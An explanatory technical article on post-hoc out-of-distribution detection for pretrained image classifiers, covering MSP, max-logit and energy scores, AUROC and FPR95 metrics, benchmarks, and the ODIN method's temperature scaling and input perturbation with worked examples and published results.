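# Post-hoc out-of-distribution scoring for pretrained classifiers: input perturbation, activation clipping and scaling, and when they help

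## Scoring inputs with a trained classifier and measuring the result

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that come from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle gives one of those ten labels to any picture, even a photograph of a mountain or a square of static, and the label does not indicate that the answer is meaningless. In medical screening or self-driving cars, a working detector would let the system pass such an input to a person or take a cautious default action.

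For image classifiers, researchers usually call an image OOD if it belongs to none of the trained classes. A blurry photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a classifier with a dog class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to distinguish a change of appearance (covariate shift) from a change of class (semantic shift).

Post-hoc methods try to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs using a trained network, without changing its weights. They are appealing mostly for practical reasons, since training a large network takes a lot of compute and the existing one can keep classifying as before. A post-hoc method computes a single-number score for each input from quantities the network already produces, and treats low-scoring inputs as OOD. The simplest scores take a line of code. More elaborate methods first change the input slightly, or clip, prune or rescale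 values inside the network, and then compute one of these simple scores.

### From an input to class probabilities

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. Near the end of the chain the image has become a vector *h* of *m* numbers, the penultimate activations. One linear layer remains. It holds a row of weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each of the *K* classes, and produces one raw output per class, the logit:

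$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

A positive weight makes activity in that unit count as evidence for the class, and a negative weight makes it count against. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1. The class with the largest logit is the prediction.

Several methods assume that the entries of *h* cannot be negative, which depends on the network's architecture. Convolutional networks, such as the ResNet family, slide small filters across the image and at the end average each filter's responses into a single number. A ResNet also applies the ReLU function, max(0, *t*), which replaces every negative value with zero, so its penultimate activations are zero or positive ("rectified"). Vision transformers (ViTs) instead cut the image into patches, represent each patch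 as a vector called a token, and mix information among the tokens. The final linear layer often reads only an extra token, the class token, whose entries can be negative. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the penultimate activations of ConvNeXt can also be negative, even though it is a convolutional network.

Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. During training, those statistics come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses stored averages from the training data, which may fit an OOD input badly and let some activations grow large.

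### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the trained classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". The exponential also turns modest logit leads into near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives the top class a probability of 95%, and a lead of 5 gives it more than 99%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

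*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a very mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes a ReLU network's probability for one class approach 1. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once the input has been scaled up enough, it stays in one region, where the logits change at constant rates. These rates differ between classes, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs an unbounded input space and pixel values have a maximum.

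A more common cause is that a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cars and trucks that is shown an image of a dog. If the dog shares a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the network will confidently label it a truck, because it had no reason to learn anything about dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue more generally that logits express uncertainty about which known label fits, which differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits.

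Classifiers can be unsure about ID images and confident about OOD ones. ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes are ID but get unsure predictions, and Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores ranked them above OOD images only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got predictions as confident as those for ImageNet images. Across 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

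From this they conclude that the whole approach is misspecified. They are surely right that no score can recover a distinction that the network never represented. This limits how well post-hoc detection can work, and the limit varies a good deal with the data. Within that limit, one score can still use the available signal better than another, and most work on post-hoc methods aims for this kind of improvement.

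### Three base scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the obvious candidate, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k P_k$$

A classifier's top probability can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is badly overconfident, because detection depends only on how the inputs rank. In one test, a digit classifier gave letters in various typefaces an average top probability of 92%, which is far too high for images that belong to none of its classes. A random digit image still outscored a random letter 85% of the time.

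MSP has a particular weakness when many classes look alike. ImageNet contains many such classes, and a perfectly ordinary ID photograph may split its probability among several of them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skipped the softmax and used the maximum logit:

$$S_{\text{max}} = \max_k z_k$$

With this change, a second class that scores almost as high as the top one no longer lowers the input's score. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, it rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Most of that gain came from two of the five test sets, artificial blobs and textures. On Places69, which contains real scenes from other categories, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

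The third base score, and the usual starting point for the activation methods, uses every logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

In their notation this score is the *negative* energy. Low energy in physics corresponds to likely states, so a higher score means the input is more likely ID. At *T* = 1 the score lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log *K*, so it behaves like a softened maximum that other large logits can raise a little.

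A short piece of algebra at *T* = 1 connects all three:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

Adding 5 to every logit raises both terms on the right by 5, so MSP doesn't change. It depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Liu and colleagues argue that the level is informative, since ID inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, and that the subtraction cancels much of that signal. In their example, the same classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD sets, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of wrongly accepted OOD images from 51.04% to 33.01%.

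They also argue from theory that the energy score lines up with the probability density of the inputs and that ordinary training raises it on ID data. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the standard training loss depends only on differences between logits. Adding a constant to all the logits of one image changes its energy score but not the loss, so training does not determine the score's level. The main reason to use the energy score is that it tends to work in practice.

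The differences between logits that MSP measures also carry some useful information. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the gap between the top logit and the others is generally wider for ID inputs. The overall level of the logits is also noisy. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes receive systematically larger logits whatever the image shows, and subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

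### The threshold rule, AUROC and FPR95

To turn a score into a decision, one picks a threshold λ:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise flag it as OOD}$$

The common choice is the λ that accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because in practice nobody knows what OOD inputs will appear. The rule fixes the rate of false alarms but doesn't limit how many OOD inputs are accepted.

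Most papers report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. It is 50% for a score that does not distinguish ID from OOD inputs and 100% for a perfect score. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

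Suppose a test has 20 ID and 10 OOD inputs, which makes 200 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. Two detectors rank the 30 inputs as follows.

| | Order, from highest score to lowest | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 19 ID, 10 OOD, 1 ID | 190 of 200 | 95% | 0% |
| Detector 2 | 18 ID, 5 OOD, 2 ID, 5 OOD | 190 of 200 | 95% | 50% |

Detector 1 scores one ID input below all ten OOD inputs, so it misranks ten pairs. But the threshold has to accept only 19 of the 20 ID inputs, so it can reject that one and sit above every OOD input. Detector 2 also misranks ten pairs, because five OOD inputs score above two ID inputs. To accept a nineteenth ID input, its threshold must drop below those five, so half the OOD set is accepted too. The detectors differ on FPR95 because it uses a single threshold, set by the lowest-scoring ID inputs, whereas AUROC averages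 over all possible thresholds.

The two measures can rank methods differently. On the CIFAR-10 classifier of Liu and colleagues, with house numbers as the OOD set, energy had a slightly worse AUROC than MSP (90.96% against 91.89%) but a much better FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49%). Someone who plans to run a detector at the 95% threshold would therefore pick energy, despite its lower AUROC.

FPR95 also has two definitions. The one used here counts ID inputs as the positive class. Other papers count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example above, that version gives 5% for detector 1 and 10% for detector 2, a much smaller gap. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without comment,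 and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) avoids the confusion by calling the OOD-positive version FNR@95. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive.

### The usual tests

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from image classification, where three datasets usually serve as ID data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of small training images in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K, usually called ImageNet, has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

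Researchers take OOD data from other datasets and remove images that overlap with the trained classes. Common choices are SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), Textures, Places365 and SUN (scenes), LSUN and iSUN (mostly scenes), and iNaturalist (plants and animals). Papers on activation methods often follow the ImageNet test in *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), which averages results over subsets of iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures.

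Results vary enough from one OOD set to the next that a method can look good on a favorable selection. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is an attempt at a shared protocol. It puts more than 30 methods into one codebase and splits the test sets into two groups. Near-OOD sets differ from the ID data in class but little in style, while far-OOD sets differ visibly in both. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets include digits, textures and scenes.

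Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps separate OOD images for tuning a method's settings, from classes that do not appear in the test. It also changes how ImageNet's OOD datasets are divided into near and far, grouping them roughly by how hard they are for existing detectors, because it is difficult to say what resembles ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes. SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and the hand-curated NINCO count as near-OOD, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O count as far-OOD. Version 1.5 treats OOD as the positive class and the first version did the opposite, so AUROCs are comparable between the two versions but FPR figures are not. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the AUROCs of the three base scores are within 0.6 of a point of one another on near-OOD data, while MSP trails by about four points on far-OOD data.

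Some images in OOD test sets actually show one of the trained classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them is scored as wrong. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 11 popular OOD sets with cleaned subsamples, and the average FPR at 95% fell from 22.6% on the original sets to 12.2% on the cleaned ones. A difference of a few points between two methods on an uncleaned set may therefore not be reliable.

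### A toy network

A network small enough to compute by hand shows how all three base scores can go wrong together. It has four penultimate units, three classes and zero biases. The weight rows are:

- class A: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 1)
- class C: (0, 1, 1, 0)

In this example, an ID input produces the penultimate activations (2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.3), and an OOD input produces (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 3.8). Each logit is the sum of two activations. For the ID input, class A gets 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6, class B gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and class C gets 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. The exponentials of these logits are about 36.60, 2.23 and 8.17, which sum to 47.0. The energy score is log 47.0 ≈ 3.85, and the MSP is 36.60 / 47.0 ≈ 0.78. For the OOD input, the exponentials are about 1.65, 49.40 and 1.35, which sum to 52.4.

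| Input | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.78 | 3.6 | 3.85 |
| OOD | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 3.9 | 3.96 |

Every score is higher for the OOD input than for the ID input, so any threshold λ low enough to accept the ID input also accepts the OOD input.

The ID input gets the lower MSP score partly because classes A and C share the second unit, so evidence for A also raises C's logit, as happens with similar-looking ImageNet classes. The OOD input's logit for class B comes almost entirely from the fourth unit. That logit is the sum of units three and four, so it would be 3.9 whether they contributed 1.95 each or, as here, 0.1 and 3.8. The imbalance is visible in the activations but lost in the sum. Sun and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in a real ResNet-50, where OOD images produced unusually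 high activations in a few units.

The numbers in the toy example were chosen to illustrate the minority of pairs that the base scores rank incorrectly. In real networks, these scores usually rank most pairs correctly, and the OOD input usually has a smaller gap between its top logit and the rest. Later post-hoc methods try to correct such ranking errors by changing the input, the temperature or the activations before computing the score.

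## Raising the temperature and perturbing the input: ODIN

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) improved on MSP by keeping its formula and changing what goes into it. They raised the softmax temperature from 1 to as much as 1,000, and they altered each image very slightly before scoring it, in the direction that made the network more confident. They called the combination ODIN, for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", and many later papers use it as a baseline.

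Perturbing the input raises the classifier's confidence on OOD inputs, where it is already too high. The perturbation therefore helps only if it raises confidence more on ID inputs.

### The procedure

ODIN has three settings: the temperature *T*, a step size ε and the threshold λ. It scores an image *x* as follows.

1. Run *x* through the network and note the predicted class ŷ.
2. Divide the logits by *T* and compute the softmax probability of ŷ, written *S*(*x*; *T*).
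3. Compute the gradient of log *S* with respect to the image. This is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, showing how fast the log score would change if that value changed.
4. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

5. Run the altered image through the network, and compute its maximum softmax probability at the same *T*.
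6. Accept the image as ID if this probability is above λ.

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. A typical ε in the original experiments was 0.0014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a third of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is too small to see.

Adversarial attacks use the same kind of signed step to lower the probability of the correct class and cause a mistake. ODIN steps in the opposite direction, raising the probability of the class the network predicts, so it needs no label. It uses the altered image only to compute the score and still classifies the original image, so ID accuracy does not change.

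### What a high temperature does

Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which class comes out on top, but it can change how two inputs rank against each other. To see how, write the gap between the top logit and the logit of class *k* as $\Delta_k = z_{\hat{y}} - z_k$. The score is then

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\Delta_k/T}}$$

When *T* is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to $1 - \Delta_k/T + \Delta_k^2/2T^2$. Liang and colleagues substitute this approximation (a second-order Taylor expansion) and get

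$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

where $U_1$ is the average gap over the other *K* − 1 classes, and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. A larger $U_1$ raises the score and a larger $U_2$ lowers it. Since $U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps, two inputs with the same $U_1$ differ in $U_2$ only if the lower logits of one are more unevenly spread.

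On a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that ID images tended to have a larger $U_1$ than OOD images. They also tended to have a larger $U_2$ at the same $U_1$, which makes detection harder. The larger $U_2$ is probably because some trained classes resemble one another and others don't. A photograph of a dog gave a high logit for dog, a fairly high one for cat, and much lower ones for car and truck. An image from outside the trained classes also had one large logit, but the rest were close together. Raising *T* shrinks the term $U_2/2T$ until only $U_1$ matters.

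A small example with four classes shows the effect. The ID input has logits (8, 7, 0, 0), with strong evidence for two similar classes, and the OOD input has logits (4, 1, 1, 1).

| Temperature | MSP of the ID input | MSP of the OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.2511 | 0.2506 |

At *T* = 1 the ID input scores lower than the OOD input, because its second class has more than a quarter of the probability. By *T* = 2 the order has reversed. At *T* = 1,000 both scores are close to 1/4, the value for four equally likely classes, but their order follows $U_1$, which is 5.67 for the ID input and 3 for the OOD input. The scores are no longer meaningful as probabilities of being correct, but that does not matter for a detector that only ranks inputs.

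The high-temperature limit has a simple form. The average gap can be rewritten as

$$U_1 = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(z_{\hat{y}} - \bar{z}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the mean of all the logits. At a very high temperature, then, MSP ranks inputs by the top logit minus the mean logit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as turning the softmax score back into a logit score. It comes close to the maximum logit, but subtracting the mean removes the overall level of the logits, so a high temperature does not recover that part of the signal.

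This also means that raising *T* ever higher helps little. Liang and colleagues prove that, without input perturbation, the detection error converges to a constant as *T* grows, because the ranking of inputs by score converges too. In their plots, the benefit had mostly levelled off by *T* = 100.

Even a moderate temperature can help. *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022), which deals with sorting users' requests by what they want, proves this for an ID and an OOD input with equal MSPs at *T* = 1. If the remaining logits of the ID input are more uneven, any temperature above 1 gives it the higher MSP. For example, suppose the exponentials of the lower logits, divided by that of the top logit, are (0.28, 0.01, 0.01) for the ID input and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for the OOD input. Both sets sum to 0.3, so both MSPs are 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77. Setting *T* = 2 replaces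 each number by its square root, so the sums become 0.73 and 0.95, and the MSPs 0.58 and 0.51. When numbers have a fixed sum, their roots add up to less if the numbers are more uneven, and a smaller sum means a higher MSP.

This depends on ID inputs having more uneven lower logits, or a larger average gap, than OOD inputs. In the toy network of the previous section, the average gap is 2.15 for the ID input and 3.5 for the OOD input, so no increase in temperature puts them in the right order.

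### What the small step does

Moving one pixel value by ε in the direction of its slope raises the log score by about ε times the size of that slope. Adding this up over all the pixel values gives

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \rVert_1$$

The last factor is the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. So the step raises each image's log score, and raises it more when the score is more sensitive to small changes in the image.

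Whether this helps is an empirical question. Liang and colleagues measured the gradient norms on a DenseNet and found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger ones than most kinds of OOD image. This was true even among images with the same score, so the perturbation can separate images that the score alone cannot. The pattern held at both *T* = 1 and *T* = 1,000. They connect it with the finding from work on adversarial attacks that tiny changes to ID images can change the softmax score a lot. They do not derive the pattern theoretically, and it is not guaranteed to hold for another network.

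The temperature also affects the step. Written out, the gradient is a weighted sum over classes:

$$\nabla_x \log S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k \, \nabla_x \left(z_{\hat{y}} - z_k\right)$$

If the predicted class has a probability of 0.99 at *T* = 1, the other classes share a total weight of 0.01, and the gradient is usually tiny. At a high temperature each class has a weight of about 1/*K*, so the gradient points in the direction that raises the average gap $U_1$. In that limit, ODIN ranks images approximately by

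$$U_1(x) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x U_1(x) \rVert_1$$

Suppose an ID and an OOD image both have a $U_1$ of 4, and the gradient of $U_1$ has an L1 norm of 1,000 for the ID image and 400 for the OOD image. With ε = 0.001, the step raises $U_1$ to about 5.0 and about 4.4, respectively.

Liang and colleagues found that detection gets worse when ε is large, and they suggest that higher-order terms in the expansion are the likely cause. The first-order formula assumes that the slopes at the original image still hold at the perturbed one, which is true only nearby. The next term grows with the square of ε, so doubling the step doubles the first-order gain but quadruples that term, and there is no particular reason for it to raise ID scores more than OOD scores. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear within each region of the input space, so their slopes change when the step crosses into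 another region.

### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. A Wide ResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer. The four classifiers had accuracy typical of good models at the time, with test errors of about 4% to 5% on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 22% on CIFAR-100.

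They tested each against seven OOD sets. Four were "cropped" and "resized" versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, made by taking random 32 by 32 pixel patches or by shrinking whole images to that size. The other three were iSUN, also shrunk, and two kinds of synthetic noise. For each OOD set, they used 1,000 held-out images to choose from ten temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and 21 step sizes between 0 and 0.004, keeping the pair with the lowest FPR95. So the method was tuned on the same kind of OOD data it was tested on, an advantage discussed in a later section.

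The table gives FPR95 for MSP and then for ODIN, in percent.

| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
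| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 88.3 → 0.5 | 98.2 → 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

ODIN improved FPR95 in every cell. The paper's abstract cites the first result, a drop from 34.7% to 4.3% with the DenseNet, which is one of the best. With the Wide ResNet on the same data, ODIN still accepted 23.4% of the OOD images, and AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%, compared with a rise from 95.3% to 99.1% for the DenseNet. The Wide ResNet was slightly more accurate as a classifier, so a better classifier does not necessarily benefit more from ODIN.

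Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that threshold detectors such as MSP and ODIN fail if the classifier's top probabilities do not already separate ID from OOD inputs well enough. They proposed changing how the classifier is trained instead.

The choice of OOD sets also calls for some caution. Zhang and colleagues left the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial, so a detector can succeed by picking up on those rather than on unfamiliar content. Yet the resized sets were harder than the cropped ones for the CIFAR-100 networks. Liang and colleagues point out that the cropped sets are further from CIFAR-100 by a statistical measure of distance between image collections. A patch cut from a large photograph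 often shows only local texture, while a shrunken photograph keeps the overall layout that CIFAR images have.

The gains were smaller on OOD images that look like the training data. When a DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the two datasets swapped, it fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. A similar test that split CIFAR-100 into known and unknown classes also gave small gains.

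### How much each part contributes

Liang and colleagues plotted detection performance against *T* without perturbing the input, and against ε at a low and a high temperature. Each change helped alone, and combining them generally worked best. In their appendix, they tuned ODIN on one OOD set and tested it on the others. In the main experiments, tuning on cropped LSUN had selected *T* = 1,000 and ε = 0. If the appendix uses the same settings, its results for ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN show the effect of temperature alone.

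The next table compares them with results at a nonzero step (0.0014 for the DenseNet and 0.0008 for the Wide ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10). A few figures differ from the main results by up to about a point.

| OOD set | DenseNet: MSP | *T* = 1,000 | *T* = 1,000 and step | Wide ResNet: MSP | *T* = 1,000 | *T* = 1,000 and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 24.1 |
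| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.9 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 35.0 | 25.6 | 18.0 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 40.6 | 28.9 | 21.3 |

Temperature scaling accounts for more than half of the improvement in every row. In the abstract's example, it lowers FPR95 from 34.7% to 6.6%, and perturbing the input lowers it by only another 2.3 points. Perturbation matters more on the resized sets and iSUN, where it roughly halves the DenseNet's remaining errors. On cropped LSUN it hurts detection with both networks, so whether it helps depends on the OOD data.

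Synthetic noise is the exception. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning chose *T* = 1 for both kinds of noise, so all of the improvement came from the perturbation step. On Gaussian noise, the step cut FPR95 from 95.4% to 0.2%. Without it, the network was more confident about most of the noise images than about its least confident ID images. This is a large improvement, but most detectors have to deal with other kinds of input.

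### Results at ImageNet scale

The perturbation step seems to stop helping on ImageNet. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found that it brought no further improvement there, so they set ε to 0 and *T* to 1,000. ODIN then needs no gradient and no second pass through the network, and its score amounts to the top logit minus the mean logit.

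Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, tried three temperatures and three step sizes on two ImageNet classifiers, and also selected ε = 0 in all four tests. In three of them they selected *T* = 1 as well, which with ε = 0 is plain MSP. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their OOD images, from ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, showed objects from ImageNet's own classes with a changed appearance rather than objects from unfamiliar classes.

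The next table lists ImageNet results from several papers as average FPR95 in percent. Huang and colleagues tested the first two networks, and Sun and colleagues tested the next two. Both groups used OOD images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures. The last row comes from *DAVIS* (2026), which re-ran older methods to compare them with a new one and added OpenImage-O as a fifth set.

| Network | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
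|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetv2-101 | 76.96 | 72.99 | 71.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.47 | 53.18 | 51.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.95 | 56.48 | 58.41 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 73.51 | 54.20 | 62.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 67.13 | 68.18 | 80.50 |

On the first four networks, ODIN beats MSP by 4 to 19 points but still accepts more than half of the OOD images, compared with 4.3% on CIFAR-10. It roughly matches energy on three of the four, although energy needs no tuning at *T* = 1. On ResNet-50, for example, ODIN's FPR95 is about two points lower because of iNaturalist and Textures, but energy does better on both scene datasets and has the higher average AUROC (86.17% against 85.41%).

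ODIN clearly beats energy only on MobileNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices. On EfficientNet-B0, MSP at *T* = 1 does best. ODIN is slightly worse on FPR95 and four points worse on AUROC, and energy is worse still, so scores that depend more directly on the size of the logits may suit this network badly.

Huang and colleagues also took the idea behind the perturbation step further, reasoning that if gradients are larger for ID inputs, their size might serve as a score. Their method, GradNorm, uses the KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal across all classes. The score is the size of that divergence's gradient with respect to the final layer's weights, so it is high when small changes to the weights would alter the divergence a lot. On ResNetv2-101, GradNorm reached an FPR95 of 54.70%, far better than ODIN's 72.99%. But in OpenOOD v1.5, its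 AUROC with CIFAR-10 was barely above chance, at 54.90% on near-OOD data and 57.55% on far-OOD data. These results are not direct evidence against ODIN, because GradNorm uses gradients with respect to weights rather than pixels, but they suggest that gradient sizes may not behave the same way across networks and datasets.

### Results in later CIFAR tests and in OpenOOD

Later tests on CIFAR reproduce part of the original gains. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 31.10% for ODIN, 35.60% for energy and 56.71% for MSP. The average hides a pattern:

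| OOD set | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 45.21 | 7.81 |
| LSUN, resized | 51.93 | 9.24 |
| iSUN | 54.57 | 11.62 |
| Places365 | 62.46 | 45.49 |
| Textures | 66.45 | 52.09 |
| SVHN | 59.66 | 60.37 |

The three large improvements are on the three sets that Liang and colleagues had also used. The gains on the other three are moderate or absent.

Reported results for ODIN conflict even on the same pair of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Sun and colleagues report that ODIN lowered FPR95 from 81.32% to 40.94%, while Huang and colleagues, using a smaller ResNet-20, report that ODIN raised it from 86.33% to 94.80%. Huang and colleagues fixed ε at 0.004, the largest value in the original search and one that the original tuning never selected, so the step may have been too large for their network. The difference between the networks could also explain the conflict.

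OpenOOD v1.5 gives the fairest overall comparison, because Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings on separate validation images. The table shows AUROC in percent for near-OOD data, then for far-OOD data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. "Mild temperature" is MSP at a temperature chosen for calibration, so that the probabilities match how often the predictions are right. Such temperatures are much lower than ODIN's usual 1,000.

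| ID data | MSP | Mild temperature | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 88.09 / 90.97 | 82.87 / 87.96 | 87.58 / 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.90 / 78.74 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.91 / 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 82.50 / 90.86 |
| ImageNet | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.14 / 87.56 | 74.75 / 89.47 | 75.89 / 89.47 |

On far-OOD data, ODIN beats MSP in three of the four rows and ties with energy on ImageNet, but on near-OOD data it is worse than MSP in all four. The mild temperature improves on MSP in every row on both kinds of data, but where ODIN also improves on MSP for far-OOD data, ODIN's gain is larger.

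The high-temperature limit offers a plausible explanation. At *T* = 1, MSP depends mostly on the predicted class's closest competitor, whereas $U_1$ gives all the other classes equal weight. Consider an OOD animal that looks equally like two trained classes, with logits (8, 8, 0, 0), and a clear ID image with logits (6, 1, 1, 1). At *T* = 1 their MSPs are 0.50 and 0.98, so the ID image correctly scores higher. Their average gaps are 5.33 and 5, so at a very high temperature the OOD animal scores higher, because of the same averaging that helped the ID input with logits (8, 7, 0, 0). Near-OOD images should produce such ties between similar classes more often than textures or digits do.

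## Perturbing the input to lower the score, or with random noise

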